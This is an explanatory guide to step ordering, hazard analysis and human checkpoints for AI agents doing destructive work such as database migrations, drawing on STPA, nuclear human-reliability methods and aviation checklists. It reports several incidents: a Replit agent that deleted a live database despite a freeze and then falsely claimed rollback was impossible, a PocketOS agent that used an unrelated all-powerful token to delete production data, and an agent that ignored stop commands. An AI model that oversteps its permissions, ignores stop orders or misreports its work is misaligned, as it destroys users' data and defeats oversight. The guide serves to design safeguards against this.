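# Designing human checks and step order for safety-critical AI agent workflows

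## The design problem and the steps that can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies now give agents procedures that engineers and administrators used to carry out, and some include a step that destroys data or opens a system to strangers if it goes wrong. Designing such a procedure means deciding the order of the steps, where a person checks the work, and who that person is. Aviation, nursing, railways and process plants have faced versions of this problem for decades, while most research on agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

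In July 2025 a procedure of this sort failed publicly. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform turns plain-language requests into software. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and by SaaStr's own account he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database anyway, with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

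The agent could do this because the half-built application and the live one shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Some queries came back empty, and the agent then ran destructive commands against the live data. In later messages the agent cited "panic", but a language model asked for a reason will generate a plausible one, so the word is poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent made this false statement because it had no access to the right internal documentation, TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported. The agent's invention of 4,000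 user records is often misreported. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, says the agent invented them to cover up the deletion, whereas The Register lists them as a separate error.

Masad promised separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit's release note *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could read the company's documentation, and that a new database screen made the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced the planning mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags any structural changes that could remove data and gets the user's approval before applying the changes to the live database.

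These changes differ in strength. Lemkin's freeze was only text in a conversation, so the agent could act against it. On July 20, the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one on such a platform. A planning mode helps users who remember to switch it on, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The company says that separating the databases prevents the agent from taking the dangerous action, whatever the conversation contains. No outside test cited here confirms this, but separation is the right kind of fix.

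### Terms and a running example

A workflow is the ordered set of steps, by agents and people, that completes a task. The executor of a step is the person or agent that carries it out. A checker is a person or system that verifies a step and can stop it, so someone who can only watch is not a checker. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who could at first only watch as her agent deleted her email in bulk. The deletions continued after she sent stop commands from her phone and ended only when she terminated the process by hand.

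A checkpoint is a place where the workflow halts until a checker has verified the work so far. Replit and other software companies also use the word for a saved snapshot of a project, which lets someone return to an earlier version but doesn't halt the workflow. Lemkin had asked for a checkpoint before every change, but the platform had no place where the agent halted.

A step is safety-critical if skipping it, doing it wrongly or doing it at the wrong time can cause serious harm. It is irreversible if undoing its effects is impossible or would take too much time, money or effort. The first irreversible step in a workflow is its point of no return. Errors fall broadly into omissions, where the executor skips a required action, and commissions, where the executor does something wrong or something nobody asked for. The Replit deletion was a commission, so a checker who only ticked off required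 steps would have had no item on the list for it.

Suppose now that a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old set of database tables to a new set. The company and all its figures are illustrative. "Production" is the live database, the one that customers' orders reach minute by minute. The agent receives a temporary administrator credential and works through eight steps:

1. Identify the target database from the change request.
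2. Back up the data.
3. Test that the backup restores.
4. Write the migration script.
5. Run the script on a copy.
6. Run the script on production.
7. Delete the old copy of the data.
8. Revoke the temporary administrator credential.

The script fills the new tables and leaves the old ones in place as the "old copy" of step 7. Customers keep ordering throughout. If the agent makes the backup at 9 a.m. and runs the script at 3 p.m., and 300 orders arrive in between, the original records of those orders exist only in the old copy. Step 7 is therefore the point of no return, even though the backup is intact.

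### Finding the dangerous steps

A list of eight steps is too coarse to show where harm can enter, so the analyst refines it with task analysis, a standard technique in human-factors work. The analyst starts from the goal, divides it into steps, and divides those into smaller operations. For each operation, the analyst notes who performs it, what they have to know beforehand, and what signals that it is complete. The analyst stops dividing when a mistake in any smaller part would do little harm.

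Step 6 looks like one command but involves seven actions: connect with the temporary credential, confirm that the connection leads to production, stop the application from writing, run the script, compare the number of records in the old and new tables, point the application at the new tables, and let customers back in. The confirmation, the pause in writing and the comparison provide all the protection, but they are easy to drop from a plan because they produce nothing that the change request asked for.

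Step 1 also involves more than its wording suggests, because a request to migrate "the customer database" may fit several databases, and names don't reliably distinguish them. According to Replit's documentation, the variable DATABASE_URL in a Replit project points to the development database inside the editor and to the production database inside the published application. Another variable can have the value "production" in a workspace that is connected to the development database. An agent that infers the target from a label can therefore mistake production for development, or development for production.

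Noting who performs each operation also reveals gaps. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reviewed frontier AI developers' published safety frameworks and related regulation, and found four control actions with no named executor, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. The companies may well have someone responsible, but the public documents don't name them. Step 8 of the migration could easily have the same gap, since an administrator issued the credential and the agent used it, and the request may not specify which of them should revoke it.

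Once the steps are laid out, the analyst can examine each one using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method from fields such as aviation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes STPA for agents that use tools. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four stages. First, the analyst defines the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. For the migration, permanent loss of customer records is a loss, and having no intact copy outside the database under change is a hazard. Second, the analyst models who can command what and what feedback they get. Here the database's owner directs the agent, the agent directs the database, and log lines and record counts provide the feedback. Third, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, and fourth, for the scenarios that could cause them.

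An unsafe control action, in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody takes the action when the situation requires it.
- Someone takes the action when it does harm.
- The action comes too early, too late or out of order.
- The action stops too soon or continues too long.

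The last question applies only to actions that have a duration. The table puts all four to three steps of the migration.

| Step | Not done | Done when harmful | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Back up | The agent reaches step 6 with no current backup. | The agent overwrites the last good backup with data that is already corrupt. | The agent makes the backup days before step 6, so it lacks recent orders. | The copying ends before the last tables, or runs on into the migration and mixes old records with new. |
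| 6. Run on production | A new version of the application goes live while its data is still in the old tables. | The agent runs the script on the wrong database, or while customers are writing to the right one. | The agent runs the script before the restore test or before the trial on a copy. | The script halts midway and splits the records between two structures, or restarts after finishing and duplicates them. |
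| 7. Delete the old copy | Personal data stays in tables that nobody maintains. | The agent deletes the tables while the application still reads from them. | The agent deletes the tables before anyone has compared them with the new ones. | With a single command, not applicable. A batch job may run past the old tables into live ones. |

Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe, such as deleting tables "while the application still reads from them". A full entry in the handbook's form also names the controller and the hazard. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's belief about them. In the handbook's example of an automatic braking unit on an aircraft, "brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct entry. "Brakes when it believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect because the belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, not the context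 in which it occurs.

That distinction would have caught the error at PocketOS, a company that runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent there (the Cursor tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, the test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume held production data, so the correct entry is "deletes a volume that production uses", regardless of what the agent had inferred about staging.

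STPA also keeps an entry in the table when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too. Having backups therefore does not remove any cell from the row for step 6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so a single unconfirmed call deleted both.

The *STPA Handbook* claims that the four categories are provably complete. The logic is sound enough, but analysts can still miss entries within each category. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on judgements but make them open to inspection.

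The four questions start from a list of control actions, but an agent with a shell and a powerful credential can take actions that nobody listed. No plan at PocketOS contained the step "delete a volume". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes a similar case, in which an agent stores information in local files and so keeps it across memory resets. Applying the four questions only to the eight intended steps would have missed both the Replit and the PocketOS deletions. The analyst should therefore apply the questions to every action the agent's tools and credentials allow, or restrict the credentials until the list is short enough to finish.

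Each entry in the table can be rewritten as a rule. "The agent deletes the old tables before anyone has compared them with the new ones" becomes "the agent must not delete the old tables until someone has compared them with the new ones". Lemkin's experience suggests that an agent may break such a rule if it exists only in the agent's instructions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* argues for making unsafe flows of information between tools impossible, whereas most current protection only makes them less likely. It cites work that restricts an agent's access or the order of its actions. For the migration, the temporary credential could lack permission to delete tables until a person has recorded the comparison.

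### Rating the steps

The table has more entries than anyone can guard with equal care, so the steps need to be ranked, mainly by severity, reversibility and reach. Severity is how bad the worst credible result would be. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the result, how difficult that would be, and how long it stays possible. Reach is how much the action can affect, which is limited by the agent's credentials, regardless of what the task needs. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging problem, but it had found an unrelated access token that allowed every operation in the hosting company's interface, including deletion. A rating based on the assigned task would have counted only the staging environment.

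The ratings below are illustrative judgements for the example company.

| Step | Severity if it goes wrong | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the target | High, through the steps that follow | Free to correct until an action uses the answer | Every later step |
| 2. Back up | High if someone comes to need the backup | Repeatable until step 6 | All customer records |
| 3. Test the restore | High if the restore lands on production | Repeatable on a separate machine | The test machine, or production by mistake |
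| 4. Write the script | None until someone runs it | Full | One file |
| 5. Run on a copy | Low if the copy is really separate | Full: discard the copy | The copy, if the credential opens nothing else |
| 6. Run on production | High | Partial: a restore loses orders newer than the backup | All customers |
| 7. Delete the old copy | High | None for orders newer than the backup | The old tables, or whatever the credential can delete |
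| 8. Revoke the credential | High if nobody does it | Easy to reissue; misuse in the meantime may be permanent | Everything the credential opens |

Steps 6 and 7 stand out, as expected. Step 1 doesn't change any database, but it belongs near the top because if the target is wrong, every later step will be done on the wrong thing, however carefully. Step 5 is rated low only on the assumption that the environment is in fact "separate". Lemkin's team thought it was experimenting safely in development, but it was working in production. Step 8 is rated high because of what happens if nobody does it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said his company's own mistake was leaving a production key on a computer.

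Reversibility is the hardest of the three to rate, partly because it expires. Replit keeps 7 days of history for restoring a production database on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. If the same command causes a migration error that surfaces on day ten, Pro and Teams customers can recover from it but Core customers can't. Reversibility also depends on earlier steps. If the backup from step 2 is unreadable and nobody ran step 3, a script that damages the old tables as it fills the new ones cannot be undone, and the point of no return moves from step 7 to step 6 without anyone noticing.

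The rating also should not rest on what the executor reports. The Replit agent described a recoverable loss as final. Conversely, PocketOS seemed to have backups but lost them together with the data, and it worked from a three-month-old copy until the hosting company recovered a newer one. A step deserves the label "reversible" when somebody has reversed it in a trial, which is the purpose of step 3.

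The three ratings are better kept in separate columns than multiplied into a single score. The score would look more exact than the judgements behind it, and a low figure for reach could hide a permanent loss for a small group of customers. Separate columns also show what kind of remedy fits, such as a narrower credential for reach or a tested backup for reversibility. The ratings don't cover how often the step fails, which needs separate evidence.

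### Harmless actions that add up

Rating steps one at a time can miss harm that results from several steps together. Suppose that the migration runs short of disk space and the agent sends three approval requests, which ask a person to allow an action. The first is to delete last night's routine backup, which looks harmless because the backup from step 2 is newer. The second is to delete the backup from step 2, which also looks harmless because the old copy is newer still. The third is to delete the old copy, as step 7 always intended, and the person agrees because the plan shows two backups. Each approval was reasonable according to the plan, but together they removed every copy of the original data.

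The failure occurred because each deletion was safe only while another intact copy existed, and the other deletions removed those copies. The person judged each request against the original plan instead of checking which copies remained. STPA can address this by describing the context as a state of the system. The condition "deletes a copy when no other intact copy exists" applies to the last request, whichever copy it targets. The handbook also explicitly allows the context to include previous actions.

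Harm can also build up gradually, without a decisive final action. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers judge individual changes, not the overall state they produce, so safeguards can loosen a little with each approval. More generally, they argue that hazards arise from interactions between parts even when no part has failed. Huang similarly argues that people authorise tasks while permission prompts cover single operations, and that the harm appears in the outcome, which nobody approved as such. A log could therefore record dozens of approvals without showing the outcome they lead to.

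Huang counts the Replit deletion as an example, but the argument overreaches there. Although the agent ran many operations without challenge, the loss came from destructive commands against a live database, and a hard stop on those commands would have prevented it. PocketOS lost its data to a single call. These two incidents have the fullest public accounts, and each involved one dangerous action that nothing blocked, so the case for watching sequences rests more on the logic above than on recorded losses. Designers should probably block single destructive actions first. They still need someone to check cumulative effects, which is easier if the interface displays them.

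### Three choices for the designer

No analysis can remove all the danger, because the company wants its records moved and the script has to access the production system to move them. The designer can still choose how to arrange the work around that step.

The order of steps is the easiest thing to change. The agent can use the same command to delete the old copy a minute after the script finishes or after a week of normal trading. Waiting a week gives customers and staff time to notice missing records while the originals still exist. But it also leaves personal data in unused tables for longer, and an administrator credential may stay active during that time.

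Deciding where to place checks is harder, because a check can catch only what is visible at that point. A person who looks just before step 6 can notice a wrong target but can't see damage the script hasn't done yet. Checking just before step 7 can reveal the damage, but too late to prevent the harm from a wrong target. Lemkin demanded something close to checks everywhere, which would have required him to judge every change in more than a hundred hours of work.

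One executor may not be enough. If the agent that chose the database in step 1 also confirms the choice before step 6, it may misread the ambiguous request the same way again and confirm its mistake. A second person or system may read the request differently. But a second check takes time and money, and it adds little if the checker sees the first answer and simply agrees.

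## Estimate how reliable each step is, early and late

A designer who knows how much harm each step can do still needs to know how often the step fails. If a run goes right only when every step does, its chance of going right is the product of the steps' chances:

P(flawless run) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose each of the eight migration steps succeeds 98 times in 100. All eight then succeed in about 85% of runs (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), so roughly one run in seven contains an error. For 99% of runs to finish without error, each step could fail only about once in 800 attempts.

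Swapping two steps leaves the result at 0.85 if each step keeps its own reliability and the failures are independent, because a product is the same in any order. Position matters because moving a step can change how reliably the agent performs it, how likely anyone is to notice a mistake, and how hard the mistake is to repair. If the agent picks the wrong database in step 1, any of steps 2 to 5 might reveal it. With a 30% chance at each of them (another illustrative figure), the mistake would reach step 6 unnoticed 24% of the time. If the mistake is in the last operation before step 6, no step remains to reveal it in time. Correcting the target before step 6 takes some rework, but by the time step 6 has run, customers' orders may be lost.

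Assuming that steps fail independently is a strong assumption. If the eight steps each failed in 2% of runs, but never in the same run, 84% of runs would be flawless. If they always failed in the same run, because one ambiguous request caused every failure, 98% would be flawless. The 98% is less reassuring than it looks, since the steps that fail together may include the one meant to catch the error.

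A radiotherapy team in the United States had this problem in November 1991. A substitute physicist picked up a chart from beside the console and programmed the machine from it. He and a doctor then confirmed that the printed settings matched the chart, but the chart belonged to another patient. The mistake came to light only after treatment had begun, when an observer asked how long it would last. The doctor said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds.

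The designer can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by measuring each step's success rate only on runs where all the earlier steps went right. The product of these conditional rates is the exact probability that every step goes right. The rates apply only to the order measured, so a designer who rearranges the steps has to measure again.

### Error probabilities for people

Engineers have estimated the probability of human error for decades, mostly for nuclear power plants. In human reliability analysis, the analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each task an error probability, and adjusts it for the conditions. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) have the analyst separately estimate how likely each error is, how likely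 it is to go uncorrected, and what would happen if it did. The analyst then proposes changes to the system and repeats the analysis with those changes.

The final *Handbook of human-reliability analysis* (1983) estimates how often operators skip items in a written procedure. When the operator ticks off items as they go, the chance of skipping any one item is 1 in 1,000 on a list of up to ten items and 3 in 1,000 on a longer list. Without ticking, the chances are 3 in 1,000 for the shorter list and 1 in 100 for the longer one. Longer lists therefore lead to more omissions both because they have more items and because the operator is more likely to skip each one. On these figures, a person ticking off items would complete every item on an eight-item list 99.2% of the time, against 94.2% for a twenty-item list. The cutoff at ten items is a simplification in the table, so adding an eleventh item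 should not be expected to triple the risk.

SPAR-H, a simpler method for the same industry, starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. The analyst multiplies that rate by a factor for each condition, such as 2 for high stress and 5 for a poor procedure. An administrator revoking a credential under both conditions would therefore fail 1 time in 100.

The multiplication can break down. Take a person who must work out which database a request means, under high stress (×2), with little experience (×10) and an incomplete procedure (×20). The factors multiply to 400, and 400 × 0.01 gives a "probability" of 4. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which q is the starting probability and F the combined factor:

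P(error) = qF / (q(F − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.80. The result is now possible, but it still depends on three judgements about how bad the conditions are. The analyst should write down the reason for each.

For tasks that no table covers, analysts ask people who know the job to estimate the probability of failure. Each expert first estimates alone, using anchors such as 0.1 for a task that people "infrequently" fail and 0.01 for one they are "unlikely" to fail. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. A company could do the same for a migration step that has no history.

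The evidence behind the tables is uneven. Swain and Guttmann drew on plant records, simulators, industrial and military data, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They write in their draft that the probabilities should be adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". That claim supports ranking ticked lists above unticked ones better than it supports the figure of 0.003. More than forty years later, in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limits.

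Across 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants, the odds that someone had deviated from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the interface was also at fault (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*). A confusing screen and a procedure that assumes a clear one may therefore do more damage together than separate multipliers for each would suggest. Xiao, Xia and colleagues also object that early methods such as THERP treated human behaviour as static and independent of context. This seems too harsh, since Swain and Guttmann give whole chapters to stress, skill and other conditions.

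None of these numbers applies to an AI agent. Fatigue and stress have no obvious counterpart in a language model, and an agent can tick off an item without carrying it out. The estimation procedure transfers better, because it requires the analyst to estimate each step separately and state the assumptions.

### Why a 50% success rate misleads

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted reliability figure for agents called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

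A model fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so a two-day horizon does not mean that it can reliably handle two days of work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is closer to what a designer needs, but one failure in five is still far too many when the task includes deleting customer records.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how quickly the usable length shrinks as the required success rate rises. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about ln(s) / ln(p). The table applies this formula to the illustrative step that succeeds 98% of the time. The last column applies the same reasoning to time, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and assuming an equal risk of failure in every minute.

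| Required success rate | Steps, at 98% each | Task length, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 11 | about 5 hours |
| 95% | 2 | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | 0 | about 14 minutes |

Risk isn't spread so evenly within real tasks, and a measured 80% horizon can differ considerably from the 5 hours shown here. The calculation still shows why a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a short dangerous task. The horizon is also measured on METR's own tasks, and harmless failures count the same as catastrophic ones.

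Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small improvements to individual steps are worth making. Raising each step's reliability from 98% to 99% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with even odds of success, from 34 to 68. It also raises the eight-step migration's chance of success from 85% to 92%.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. For example, two agents could each succeed on 90% of attempts, but one has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt at any task, while the other always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. If each task is run eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on only 43% of tasks, and the second on 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because the company can find the kind of task it fails and give that to someone else.

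Benchmark designers often write this measure as pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds. That suits work where someone can choose the best of several attempts, but not a one-time step such as migrating a production database. Before comparing two agents, a buyer should check which measure the vendor quotes.

The company can repeat steps 4 and 5 eight times on fresh copies of the data at little cost. If the scripts differ in ways that matter, the change request probably doesn't specify enough. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence unless someone already knows the right answer, because all eight may misread the request in the same way. Choosing the most common answer may not help much. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made long runs only marginally more reliable with Gemma3 12B, a mid-sized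 Google model.

### Whether early mistakes cause later ones

The series formula with a single value of p assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 50 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, each model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

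All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a small constant error rate could not explain the result.

The growing length of the conversation might have confused the models, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will follow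 a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer back to their previous answers, which may be why. Many current agents also reason before they act, so self-conditioning may not affect them, but a result from one family of thinking models on an addition task doesn't show that other agents are free of it. The experiment takes few enough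 resources that a designer can repeat it on the agent that will do the work.

Frontier models were already very reliable at this kind of task in 2025. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If every addition carried the same risk, GPT-5 would make one error in roughly 9,800 steps and Claude one in 1,900. Both error rates are lower than the THERP figure for a person ticking off items on a short list. But step 1 of the migration consists almost entirely of interpretation, which looking up a number doesn't require.

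Evidence from more realistic work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of those in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough, and the researchers admit that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective in such tasks. The sample also contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often an agent makes an early mistake and recovers.

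A company's logs can show where its agent first goes wrong. If every step were 98% reliable, first errors would be spread almost evenly, with 2.0% of runs failing first at step 1 and 1.7% at step 8. A cluster at step 1 suggests that the request is unclear. A cluster near the end suggests that either the late steps are harder or the agent is deteriorating, and repeating a late step in a fresh session would help show which. The log has to record the first wrong step, which may come before the one where the run stopped. If the agent chooses the wrong database in step 1 and the script crashes in step 6, a log that records only crashes will place the error at step 6.

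Asking the agent to recheck its own work gave mixed results in the addition task. Gemma3 models improved at first, but each check lengthened the conversation, so they reached their context limit sooner. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Removing old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent part of the conversation. That was safe because the latest total contained everything the model needed. An agent running a migration also needs details from earlier steps, and it is dangerous if it forgets which database it backed up. If step 5 took six failed attempts, the company could start step 6 in a new session that contains the tested script, the confirmed target and the location of the backup, but not the record of failures.

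### Estimating failure rates from logs

Once a step has run many times, its own record is better evidence than a benchmark. If step 5 has failed in 2 of 100 runs, dividing failures by runs gives an estimated failure rate of 2%. The same calculation gives 0% for a step with no failures in three runs, which is too confident.

A common correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first run. After f failures in n runs, the average of the rates that remain plausible is:

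(f + 1) / (n + 2)

For 2 failures in 100 runs, this gives 3/102, or 2.9%. For no failures in three runs, it gives 1/5, which mostly reflects the lack of data. The range matters as much as the average. With 2 failures in 100 runs, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between about 0.6% and 7%. If all eight steps failed at the lower rate, 95% of migrations would be flawless, compared with only 56% at the upper rate.

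A step's failure rate is the number of times it failed divided by the number of runs that reached it. If 100 runs start and ten stop before step 6, the denominator for step 6 is 90. Incident reports alone can't supply a failure rate, because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. The Chinese nuclear data have this limitation, and Xiao and colleagues add that such reports probably miss problems that operators noticed and fixed on the spot. An agent's log can also miss failures if the agent itself decides what counts as one. The past runs also have to resemble the next one. A new model version, a different credential or a reworded instruction can make the old failure rate a poor estimate.

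This method rarely detects rare, severe failures. If a step destroys data once in 1,000 runs, 100 test runs have a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, starting from the same uniform prior, a company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Few companies will run 3,000 test migrations of a customer database. Yet a software vendor whose agent performs 500 migrations a year for its clients would have a 39% chance of at least one such loss each year.

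Counting all failures together makes this worse. The two failures in step 5 might both be syntax errors that stopped the script harmlessly, which would not show how often the agent connects to production when it should connect to the copy. That failure needs a separate count, and even zero occurrences in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. Test runs may also lack the conditions that make the severe failure possible. At PocketOS, 100 test runs would not have revealed the danger unless at least one had included the stray access token.

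Near misses provide some warning, if the log records them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets after three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985. Each of those flights had succeeded, and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. A log that recorded only whether the shuttle returned would not have shown the damage. In the migration, a near miss would be a run in which the agent tried to open the wrong database but lacked permission. The company should count that run as a failure of step 1, even though the data survived.

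Even a careful log will probably never contain enough runs of step 7, the deletion, to show that it fails rarely enough to risk a permanent loss. The company should assume that the deletion can go wrong and choose safeguards based on how severe and far-reaching the damage could be, whatever the success rate so far.

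## Order the steps against interruption and forgetting

A step's place in the order can make it less reliable. An interruption may come just before the step, or the person doing the work may already think the job is finished. Aviation researchers have studied both problems in pilots' checklists.

### Critical items first

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews at one American airline over 72 flights and about 140 hours for their 1990 NASA report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports.

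Degani and Wiener conclude that very critical items should come first on a checklist, because the first item has the best chance of getting done. The pilot at the controls usually calls for a checklist when there is little else to do. A captain, for example, asks for the taxi checklist once the aircraft is clear of obstacles and the crew knows its route. As time passes, a radio call or another task is more likely to interrupt the crew, so each later item is less likely to be completed.

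Suppose that after each item there is a 3% chance that the crew is interrupted and never returns to the list. The crew always reaches the first item but reaches the tenth only 76% of the time (0.97⁹ ≈ 0.76). The 3% is illustrative, because the field study did not measure such a rate. Degani and Wiener present the rule as their own reasoned position, formed after watching many checklists, not as an experimental result. In *Cockpit Checklists*, the later journal version, they add that the study was "not intended to provide statistical estimates".

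There is also good reason to put critical items last, because a check close to the moment of use can catch anything that has changed since an earlier one. In 1968 a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed after taking off without flaps, the panels that extend from a wing to give it enough lift at low speed. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board then recommended checklists that remind the crew of every critical item immediately before takeoff.

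Degani and Wiener object that a late check competes for the crew's attention with everything else that happens near the runway. On Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 leaving Dallas-Fort Worth, the flaps item came late in the taxi checklist, after a separate list for starting an engine. The crew began starting the engine when they believed they were fourth in line for takeoff. Within 15 seconds, the controller cleared them onto the runway. According to the Board, the cockpit recording shows a distinct change in how the crew handled the rest of the checklist, apparently because they wanted to avoid a delay on the runway. The aircraft took off without its flaps extended and crashed.

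Their solution is to do the critical item early and repeat it just before takeoff if the data behind it may have changed. The correct flap setting, for instance, depends on the runway, which can change while the aircraft is taxiing. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed after taking off from Detroit, also without flaps. The Board could not establish why the first officer had not extended them, but it raised the possibility that the first officer expected a new setting after a change of runway and put the job off until the runway was certain. Degani and Wiener would repeat only one or two items, because they fear that too much repetition would make crews less careful with the whole list.

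These accidents illustrate the argument but can't test it, because they don't show how often late checks succeed, and the Delta crew might have rushed an early flaps item too. Both aircraft had an automatic warning for a wrong takeoff configuration, and both warnings failed, so having an alarm is a weak reason to accept a poor step order.

An early place in the order matters most for steps that can be skipped without anyone noticing. An aircraft taxis equally well with its flaps in or out, so the crew gets no hint that they forgot to extend them. During a landing, extending the flaps changes the aircraft's speed and pitch, so the crew has a better chance of noticing the omission. Degani and Wiener searched reports to a voluntary incident database from 1983 to 1989 and found none of a crew landing without flaps. Pilots may not have reported such landings, but the change in speed and pitch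 is also a plausible explanation. A migration aimed at the wrong database resembles the taxiing aircraft, because every command may succeed without revealing the mistake.

A checklist item can also come too early. At Denver, a crew reached the fuel item on the preflight checklist before the aircraft had been fuelled. They postponed it, finished the list, and took off. About ten minutes later, the second officer noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft, and they returned to Denver. The person who reported the incident estimated that fuelling finished after the preflight checklist on about 75% of their company's departures from Denver. A paper checklist can't bring back a postponed item, so someone has to remember it. Degani and Wiener generally let "critical first" override their advice to match the list to the timing of outside work, but this case shows a limit to that rule. A critical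 item should go at the earliest point when someone can complete it.

### What interruptions do to people

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested 300 students on a seven-step procedure. The letters of UNRAVEL gave the order, and each step required a small decision about characters on a screen, such as whether one was red or yellow. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box before continuing.

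In one experiment, students chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately after interruptions that lasted 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step took, raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The interruptions did not affect mistakes within a step, such as misjudging a colour.

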